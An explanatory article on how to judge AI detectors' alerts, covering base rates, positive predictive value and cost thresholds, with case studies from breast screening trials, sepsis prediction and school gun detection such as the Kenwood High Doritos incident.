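The graph doesn't show the base rate, so it can't show on its own whether an alert is worth acting on. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls the two rates irrelevant to the choice of treatment, because a doctor needs the probability of disease given the evidence, and both rates are calculated from patients whose condition is already known. That seems too strong, since anyone who knows the base rate can convert the two rates into a PPV.

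### What the area under the curve conceals

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. It is also the detector's average sensitivity over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%, but an operator looking for rare targets can use only a tiny part of that range.

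Consider two invented detectors whose curves consist of straight lines. Detector A finds 60% of targets at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, then improves slowly. Detector B finds 90% at a false alarm rate of 10% but under 1% at a rate of 0.1%. Both examine a million cases that include 100 targets:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Targets found with 1,000 false alarms | 60 | about 1 |
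| False alarms needed to find 60 targets | 1,000 | about 67,000 |

Detector B has the larger area under its curve but would be almost useless here. The two curves cross at a false alarm rate of about 7%, and B is better only at higher rates. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes a relevant objection, that a measure averaged over all the possibilities is "worthless" if someone knows which side of the crossing they will operate on.

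*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) proves that a larger area raises the upper limit on how much benefit a detector can bring over a range of thresholds. The lower limit doesn't depend on the area, so a large area doesn't guarantee a benefit.

### When an alert is worth acting on

An alert with a 0.5% chance of being right may still deserve a response if the response is cheap. Let $p$ be the probability that a target is present, $C_{\text{FA}}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FA}}$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is cheaper when

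$$p>\frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version, which implies that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Suppose that the response to a gun alert is for someone to look at the clip, and that missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as wasting her time. She should look whenever the probability exceeds 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The rare-target alerts, at 0.5%, pass easily. Now suppose that the response is to send armed police, and that a miss is 100 times as bad as sending them to a harmless student. The probability has to exceed 1/101, or about 1%, and the same alerts fail. (These costs are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones.)

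An operator can apply the same reasoning to the whole system by calculating its net benefit, a measure that *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives from the same comparison of costs:

$$\text{net benefit}=\text{correct alerts}-\text{false alarms}\times\frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If responding to a false alert does little harm, the detector's 80 correct alerts and 15,000 false ones give a net benefit of 80 − 1.5 = 78.5. If responding does 100 times as much harm, the net benefit is 80 − 150 = −70, which is worse than ignoring every alert.

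The cost of a miss should include only the harm that a response would have prevented. If the robbers would be gone before the police could arrive, missing the robbery is little worse than detecting it. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines and finds this mistake in a published set of loan data. The data's cost table assigns a cost to turning away a good customer but none to turning away a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of cash either way.

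The rule also needs a probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for a new base rate. Suppose a network was trained on data in which half the cases were targets, and its scores were accurate probabilities for that data. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1. If only one case in 10,000 is a target when the network is in use, the odds shrink by a factor of 9,999, and the same score means a probability of about 1%. This correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, so it doesn't account for darker pictures from the new cameras.

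### Adding a second check

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 examines every alert in the rare-target setting, and her errors are independent of the detector's. She confirms 72 of the 80 correct alerts and about 1,500 of the 15,000 false ones, so 4.6% of the confirmed alerts are correct. That is nearly nine times the earlier share and, at the costs above, enough to justify sending the police. But the system now misses 28 guns in 100 instead of 20.

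*Bayesian updating and sequential testing* discusses repeated tests as a remedy for low PPV, and in theory they are very effective. Three independent checks of this quality would leave about 58 correct alerts and 15 false ones, but would also miss 42 of every 100 guns.

In practice, the reviewer's errors are unlikely to be independent of the detector's. The only harmless objects she sees are those the detector classified as guns, and many of these may look like guns to her too. If she confirms half of them instead of a tenth, 7,500 false alarms remain and the PPV is just under 1%, which is slightly too low to justify the armed response. If she confirms nine in ten, the check achieves nothing. The usefulness of the check depends on how well she does on the flagged scenes. Her specificity over all scenes could still be 0.9 or higher in either case, because the detector flags only about 1.5%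 of them.

Shared errors have one advantage. The guns the detector finds are probably the easier ones to spot, so the reviewer may confirm more than 90% of them. But this could raise the number of correct alerts from 72 to 80 at most, a small gain compared with thousands of extra false alarms.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) compared the errors of two automated triage systems on 82,332 cases. Each system was wrong about a fifth of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. When the first system erred, the second also erred about 69% of the time.

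Using a more accurate model as the second check may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. The tests used written questions, so the figures may not apply to images or to human reviewers, who have their own problems with rare targets.

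### Why published accuracy figures are hard to compare

Two vendors can publish truthful figures that are barely comparable, partly because their tests have different base rates. In the earlier example of the Bolivian robbery classifier, half the clips were robberies and 89% of the alerts were correct. If only one clip in 10,000 were a robbery, fewer than one alert in a thousand would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

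Live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist, is a real example. According to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, London's Metropolitan Police reported false alerts for 0.0003% of more than three million faces. South West Londoner gives the force a false alert rate of 0.56% for 2025, apparently as a share of alerts, which would mean that over 99% were correct. British Transport Police had about the same rate per face in a trial at London stations, with one false alert from over 330,000 faces. But Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) points out that the station cameras raised no correct alerts. One alert is far too few to estimate PPV reliably, but a low false alarm rate per face evidently doesn't guarantee a high PPV.

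The choice of denominator can produce an even larger gap between error rates. In 2019 the Metropolitan Police put its system's error rate at 0.1%, while a University of Essex study put it at 81%. According to a privacy advocate quoted by Verdict, the police divided false matches by all the faces scanned, while the researchers divided them by the matches reported. Both figures could be right, but only the second measures how often the alerts officers receive are wrong.

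Even a rate per face depends on how many people the system is looking for. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives two false alert rates for the same software at the same threshold: 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. The laboratory scaled both rates down from a test with 180,000 photographs, which produced seven false alerts from about 4,000 walks past the cameras. It counted each walk once, even if both cameras filmed it. A vendor that counted every frame would have a far larger denominator and could report a much smaller rate.

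Vendors and operators may also disagree about what makes an alert correct. A vendor might count a gun detector's alert about a realistic toy as a success, while the school counts it as a false alarm. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed true alerts. For one deployment in Hammersmith, it lists seven confirmed true alerts, one unconfirmed, and a false alert rate of 0%. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against live facial recognition, says its observers saw people trigger alerts that officers didn't follow up but sometimes recorded as true.

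Misses are even harder to count, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. To measure them, the laboratory recruited 401 people, added their photographs to the watchlist and scanned their badges each time they walked past. The software recognised them 89% of the time at the threshold above.

If two vendors publish sensitivity and false alarm rates for the same cases, counted in the same way, a buyer can compare their detectors without knowing the base rate, because the one with the higher likelihood ratio will have the higher PPV wherever both rates hold. *HALLMARK* (2026) applies this to AI tools that look for invented references in research papers. If 2% of references were fake, 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's alerts would be correct, compared with 4.0% of GPT-5.1's, although Gemini detects fewer of the fakes. The ratio is a poor measure of how much a detector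 misses. A detector that found only one gun in a hundred would still have a higher ratio than most of its rivals if it almost never raised a false alarm.

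## How well do detectors work in medicine?

Few women who attend breast screening have cancer, so false alarms are a constant problem. Standard screening in southwest Sweden finds about five cancers for every 1,000 women. Some of the best evidence that a detector can help comes from a randomised trial there, which compared screening with and without one in more than 100,000 women.

### The MASAI trial

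European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), but many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could replace much of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

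The software was Transpara, a commercial detector. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. They used biopsy results to label more than 10,000 cancers. They also labelled areas of earlier mammograms where radiologists had missed a visible cancer, so the network could learn from those cases.

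In the AI group, an examination went through four steps:

1. Transpara gave it a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale designed to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read the images without the marks first, then turned them on.
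4. The radiologists either cleared the woman or recalled her for more tests. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that they wanted the score to influence the radiologists. A radiologist who knows that cancer is very unlikely in one batch of images and much more likely in another should be slower to recall women from the first batch and quicker to do so from the second.

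The radiologists often overruled the software, though. Their instructions were to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in this group. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they recalled overall.

To count misses, the researchers followed the women for two years and looked for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this final result. The table combines it with the earlier results.

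| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalls that were correct | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
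| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Most of the reduction in readings follows from the design, because Transpara gave only 7.2% of examinations a score of 10 and nearly all the others had one reader instead of two. The researchers counted readings rather than hours, so the saving in time could be larger or smaller. It was harder to determine whether removing so many second readings would let more cancers through.

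### Non-inferior does not mean better

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means that its main aim was to show that the new method is not much worse than the old one. This is a sensible aim when the new method has some other advantage, in this case less work for radiologists. Before the trial, the researchers decided that they would accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The ratio of the two rates, with its 95% confidence interval, was

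$$\frac{1.55}{1.76}=0.88\qquad(0.65\text{ to }1.18)$$

AI-supported screening passed because the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, is below 1.20. Showing that it was better would have required an upper end below 1. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the AI had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

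Much of the publicity left this out. *MASAI RCT* (2026), a page from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, announced a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate". HealthDay (2026) also reported a 12% reduction, but a second HealthDay article a week later correctly called the rate non-inferior. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts, 82 and 93, but not the confidence interval. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a radiologist not involved in the trial praised the 12% reduction as a clinically relevant improvement. An expert panel was more careful, calling the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

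A 12% reduction in interval cancers is still the trial's best single estimate, and the AI may well have prevented some. But the trial was too small to establish a reduction of that size. By a rough calculation, with 93 interval cancers in the control group, the AI group would have needed about 68 or fewer for the difference to be statistically significant.

Chance could also explain the reported 27% reduction in aggressive interval cancers. That figure compares 43 cancers with 59, and Gommers and colleagues report the counts descriptively, without testing the difference. A standard calculation from the counts gives a ratio of 0.73 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

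### What became of the extra cancers?

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it's harder to interpret than it looks, because the calculation can include only the cancers that somebody has found:

$$\frac{338}{338+82}=80.5\%\qquad\frac{262}{262+93}=73.8\%$$

The AI group had 420 known cancers in total and the control group had 355. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

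Chance may account for some of the other 65. The rest would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer before it grows or spreads can make treatment easier and may save the woman's life. But some cancers would never have caused harm, and finding one of these is overdiagnosis, which may lead to surgery the woman didn't need. Overdiagnosis raises the calculated sensitivity as much as a useful discovery does, because both add a cancer to the top and the bottom of the fraction.

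The types of cancer give some indication of which explanation is right. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had started to grow into surrounding tissue, and the other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not. Doctors worry most about overdiagnosis with low-grade in situ cancers, and each group had three of these. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, as we would expect from earlier detection. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, which rose from 67 to 100, and some of these cancers might never have caused the women any problems.

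The next round of screening could help settle this. If the AI found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time, particularly advanced ones. If it mostly found harmless cancers, that number should drop little or not at all. None of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

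It is also uncertain how far the result applies elsewhere. A single unit in Malmö read all the mammograms, which came from one brand of machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The trial also used an older version of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a newer one on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given the top score was about the same (44.5% and 45.0%). Upgrading may therefore help more with detecting cancers that radiologists already find than with detecting those they miss.

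A larger trial should provide some of the missing evidence. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a plan to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. The trial will test whether one specialist with AI can review most of the images that now need two specialists. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the launch in November 2026. Lund University says many Swedish regions have already started to introduce AI-supported screening.

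### A larger study in Germany

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women, more than four times as many as MASAI, but did not assign them at random. The women in their study, PRAIM, were screened at 12 German sites on five makes of machine. The 119 radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used it.

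The software, Vara MG, applied a "normal" tag to the examinations it scored as least suspicious, which made up 59% of the AI group. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, the software then displayed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Showing the alert only after the radiologist's first judgement makes it less likely to sway that judgement.

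Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann's team probably overstates the benefit when it writes that the 204 would otherwise have been missed. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

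After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The adjustment reversed two comparisons between the AI and control groups. In the raw figures, the AI group had more recalls (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000), and a slightly smaller share of them was correct (14.5% versus 15.6%). During the study, the team learned that some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the AI group contained too many healthy women. The team changed its analysis to correct for the tag and for which radiologists had read each examination. The correction seems reasonable, and it passed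 several checks, including one with a sham intervention that should have had no effect and had none. MASAI didn't need this kind of correction because a computer assigned each woman to a group.

PRAIM also raises more concern about overdiagnosis. The rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 with AI, while invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that chance could explain. In situ cancers were therefore more than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM, compared with 30% in MASAI. The study had no data on interval cancers when it was published, so it couldn't show whether finding more cancers at screening led to fewer between screenings. Some of its authors worked for Vara, which makes the software.

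Eisemann's team also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the software tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read and would have recalled 15% fewer women. They would have missed the 20 cancers that they found in that group, but the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Actual results could differ from this calculation, because radiologists who knew that the easy cases had been removed might read the remaining ones differently.

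### Finding polyps during a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on its lining. The most important polyps are adenomas, because some turn into cancer if nobody removes them. A detector can analyze the video as the doctor works and mark anything that looks like a polyp. Trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

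Sánchez describes two randomised trials. In the first, Repici and colleagues studied 685 patients at several centres, and the adenoma detection rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without. In the second, Wang and colleagues studied 1,058 patients and found rates of 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without. These large improvements suggest that doctors often overlook visible adenomas.

False alarms do less harm in colonoscopy than in most uses of a detector. The doctor already has the camera in the right place and can usually dismiss a fold or a bubble by looking again. In breast screening, by contrast, a false alarm can mean a recall, an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy.

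Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it. In Repici's trial, the gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. The share of patients with an adenoma of 5 millimetres or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 millimetres rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Most small adenomas never become cancer, so a gain of 14 percentage points in detection won't produce a similar fall in cancer. The software could also do harm that these trials couldn't detect, because another study found that once doctors were used to working with it, they detected fewer adenomas without it than they had before.

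### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, supplied a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from the measurements, diagnoses and other entries in their medical record. It raised alerts in the same way as the other detectors here, although it didn't use images.

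*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) independently tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. Epic's own documents had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

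At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors little new information, since only 183 were for patients who hadn't received antibiotics promptly.

Changing the alert threshold couldn't have fixed the model. A lower threshold would have found more of the 1,709 patients it missed, but it would also have added alerts in a hospital where nearly one stay in five already triggered one. The underlying problem was that the scores separated patients with sepsis from the others poorly, largely because of the data. Epic had developed the model with a definition of sepsis that relied on billing records, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The model also used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an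 input. These orders are a shortcut, like the watermarks that image classifiers learn to use. They predict sepsis well because doctors place them when they already suspect an infection, which is when an early warning is least useful.

The problem lasted because a doctor at the bedside can see that one alert is wrong, but can't see that a model ranks thousands of patients badly. Sánchez makes a similar point about this case, in which routine use had not revealed the model's poor calibration. Finding the problem required comparing the scores with what happened to the patients.

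Wong's figures are for the old model. In 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised it to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on antibiotic orders. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. These changes address the main causes of the failure, but a hospital would still need to test the new version on its own patients.

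### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Google developed a network that detected the condition in photographs of the eye about as well as specialists did. In Thailand, nurses took the photographs and sent them to specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for the result. The network could produce a result while the patient was still at the clinic.

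*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), by Beede and colleagues at Google, describes what happened when 11 Thai clinics used the system. The main problem was image quality. The system rejected any photograph it rated too poor to assess, which in the first months meant 21% of 1,838 images. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken, so many photographs came out dim or blurred.

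Rejecting a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but the system's quality threshold was strict enough to exclude some images that nurses thought were readable. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections added delays, because each photograph had to be uploaded before the system could assess it. The problems therefore came more from image quality and workflow than from the network's ability to recognise disease.

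Later results from Thailand were much better. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the national screening programme. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked the same images detected 84.8%. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists. The study showed that the system could work in ordinary Thai clinics, though it still needed usable photographs.

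### Conditions for success

MASAI had much less trouble with its images than the Thai clinics had with their photographs. Radiographers in the AI group took standard views on one type of machine, and only 0.1% of women had to return because of a poor image. The software failed to produce a score for another 0.7%. PRAIM shows that a detector can work with several makes of machine, but trained staff still took the same four views of every woman. A developer who can't rely on such consistent images should test the detector with the cameras, rooms and staff that will be used in practice before trying to gain another percentage point of accuracy.

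A well-defined target helps at least as much. A pathologist can examine tissue from a breast or a polyp and usually say whether the detector was right. Sepsis has no single test like this, and researchers who use different definitions will count different patients as having it. How well the target is defined also seems to affect whether doctors can use an AI's answer. Sánchez contrasts the detection trials with one in which doctors worked out diagnoses from written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model on its own scored 92%. A radiologist who sees a mark on a mammogram only has to check one place for one disease, whereas a doctor who gets a list of possible diagnoses has to decide what to do with it. That may explain the difference between the trials, but this was a single trial of an old model.

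Medical researchers can also find out later which alerts and which clear results were wrong. Cancer registries let the MASAI team count interval cancers, and biopsies gave Transpara's developers examples of cancers that radiologists had missed. A detector that learned only from radiologists' opinions would probably also have learned their mistakes. Eisemann's team plans to use follow-up to check the more than 1,100 safety-net alerts that radiologists rejected. If many of those women later turn out to have cancer, the radiologists were too quick to dismiss the software, but if few do, the rejections spared women a needless recall.

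The remaining condition, a clinician who makes the final decision, has weaker support than the others. In MASAI, radiologists cleared most of the women with the highest scores and kept false alarms low. But no group in the trial let the software decide alone, so the results don't show how much the radiologists' judgement added. Some systems already work without a specialist checking the result at the time. Sánchez describes a trial of one such system, a retinopathy detector, in 900 people with diabetes. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets set in advance for American regulators. If such a system raises a false alarm, the patient sees an eye specialist who can correct it before any treatment begins, but a patient whose disease it misses goes home and may not be checked again until the next screening.

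## How well do detectors work in policing and schools?

A school has almost nothing to check a gun detector against, whereas a hospital can check a mammogram detector against biopsies and cancer registries. Guns are so rare in any one school that a year of use may not include one, and nobody learns about a gun that was carried in and out unnoticed. The evidence is therefore much more limited than in medicine, and consists mostly of audits, a few informal tests and detailed accounts of particular failures.

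Some schools use the technology anyway. *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports an American survey in which 25% of district leaders and principals said their schools use AI cameras to detect threats or fights, and 21% reported screening systems that identify weapons without metal detectors. Only 157 people were eligible to answer this question, so each figure could easily be off by six or seven percentage points.

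### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's school district has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert, whose software looks for guns in video from the district's existing cameras. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School, was sitting outside with three friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools gives this timeline:

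| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

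Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

Somebody at Omnilert had apparently looked at the image before the district did. In CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for* gun, a company spokesperson says that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company verified it and forwarded it within seconds. So the first human check approved the alert and the second rejected it. (The same article puts the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and a later statement from Omnilert both put it well before.)

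The second check worked and took about two minutes, but it didn't protect Allen because the alert had gone to 15 people at once, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal was supposed to receive it only for awareness. According to the Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. Someone zooming in on a phone can miss an incoming text, and the principal reported noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

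The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app rather than text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to prove this. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking a chip bag for a gun* also reports a finding that the district loses control of the notifications once the police are involved.

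Sending unconfirmed alerts only to the reviewers seems like a better remedy than training, because a principal then couldn't act on one by mistake. But the principal would learn of a real gun a minute or two later, which could matter a great deal in a shooting. A district could avoid most of that delay by sending the principal an alert clearly marked as unchecked, and replacing the image with the word "cancelled" if the reviewers rejected it.

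### What the lawsuit alleges

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials in November 2026. No court has ruled on their claims. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges the alert had a 90% confidence rating. The complaint also alleges that the reviewers recognised the object as a bag of crisps, that the principal later sent a screenshot of Allen to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police, and that officers were on their way by 7:21.

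Simpson (2026) summarizes the lawsuit's account of the stop in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. At least six police cars arrived, and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. They allegedly handcuffed and searched all four students. One officer commented, "It's the Omnilert." If that is accurate, at least one officer knew that the report had started with software. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for a gun*, the suit also claims that the officers had the picture of Allen and didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

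The students' complaint, as WMAR-2 News reports it, says that the principal overrode the cancellation, while the inspector general's account says that the principal didn't know about it. The difference matters for who is to blame, but in both accounts the system let an unauthorised person restart a response that the authorised people had stopped.

Omnilert apologised to the students in its reply to the suit. It told WMAR-2 News that it designed the system to send anything that could be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It also said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. Setting the threshold this way is reasonable if a false alarm takes only a minute of a reviewer's time, but the false alarm at Kenwood had far more serious consequences.

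### What set off the alert?

The company and the inspector general disagree about what the software mistook for a gun. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the Doritos bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general traced the alert to Allen's hand near his hip and says the software did not detect the bag as a threat.

Both could be partly right, because a neural network scores a whole patch of pixels, which could include a hand and what it holds. An engineer could test this by running the detector on the image with the bag edited out, then again with the bag restored and the hand changed. The answer would matter to other students because nearly everyone holds a phone near their hip, while few people carry shiny foil in awkward light.

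The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software only analyzes a moving object and doesn't use race or gender. But this doesn't rule out bias, because a network that never receives a person's race as an input can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if a dark object has less contrast against darker skin in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing false alarms per hour on footage of people with different skin tones. Allen's grandfather also doubted that the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software couldn't settle that question, because it concerns how people respond to an alert.

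### Fewer than one alert in a hundred

The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general reported that fewer than 1% required anyone to notify law enforcement. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* says the lawsuit cites the same report for the claim that over 99% of alerts were false positives that needed no police response. The two claims differ slightly, because a reviewer might cancel an alert about a realistic toy or a police officer's gun even though the software detected what its makers intended. The positive predictive value could therefore be somewhat above 1%.

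The share of alarms caused by real guns is still very low, even though the software makes few mistakes for the amount of video it processes. The students' lawyer claims that the county gets 12 false positives a day. The district says that the system uses more than 7,000 cameras, and the inspector general says 9,500. At 12 false alarms a day, each camera would raise one about every two years. It would be hard to find a security guard with as good a record, but thousands of cameras together still produce a steady stream of false alarms, and guns almost never appear.

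If each alert takes two minutes to review, 12 alerts a day take each reviewer only 24 minutes. This alert rate would be intolerable only if alerts reached armed police without review, and Kenwood shows how that can happen even in a district with a procedure against it.

ZeroEyes, another large vendor, sends its alerts to analysts at its own operations centre. A company spokesperson said in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the analysts' screens stay blank until the software flags something, and that the company has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. That total is weak evidence of accuracy because it doesn't separate real guns from fake ones and comes without counts of false alarms or misses.

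In December 2025 a ZeroEyes alert about a clarinet sent a Florida middle school into lockdown. The Washington Post reported that the student was wearing a military costume for a themed school day and held the instrument like a rifle. A ZeroEyes analyst reviewed the image and passed it on, and the company defended the decision. Much the same context misled both the software and the analyst, while a teacher in the corridor would have known about the costumes.

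### A gun that no detector saw

Antioch High School in Nashville also used Omnilert. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The software was running but raised no alert.

News reports said that the gun hadn't been visible from where the cameras were. Omnilert made a narrower claim to Undark, that there were cameras at the location but the student did not brandish the weapon "within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection". This leaves open the possibility that a camera not running detection recorded the gun. The company has since advised schools to turn detection on for every eligible camera where they can.

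Cost is one reason for such gaps. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school districts. Those with AI cameras reported licence fees of $100 to $300 per camera each year, and districts typically put the software on only some of a school's cameras. In a school with 100 cameras and 40 licences, the detector would miss any weapon that appeared only on the other 60 cameras, however well it scored in tests.

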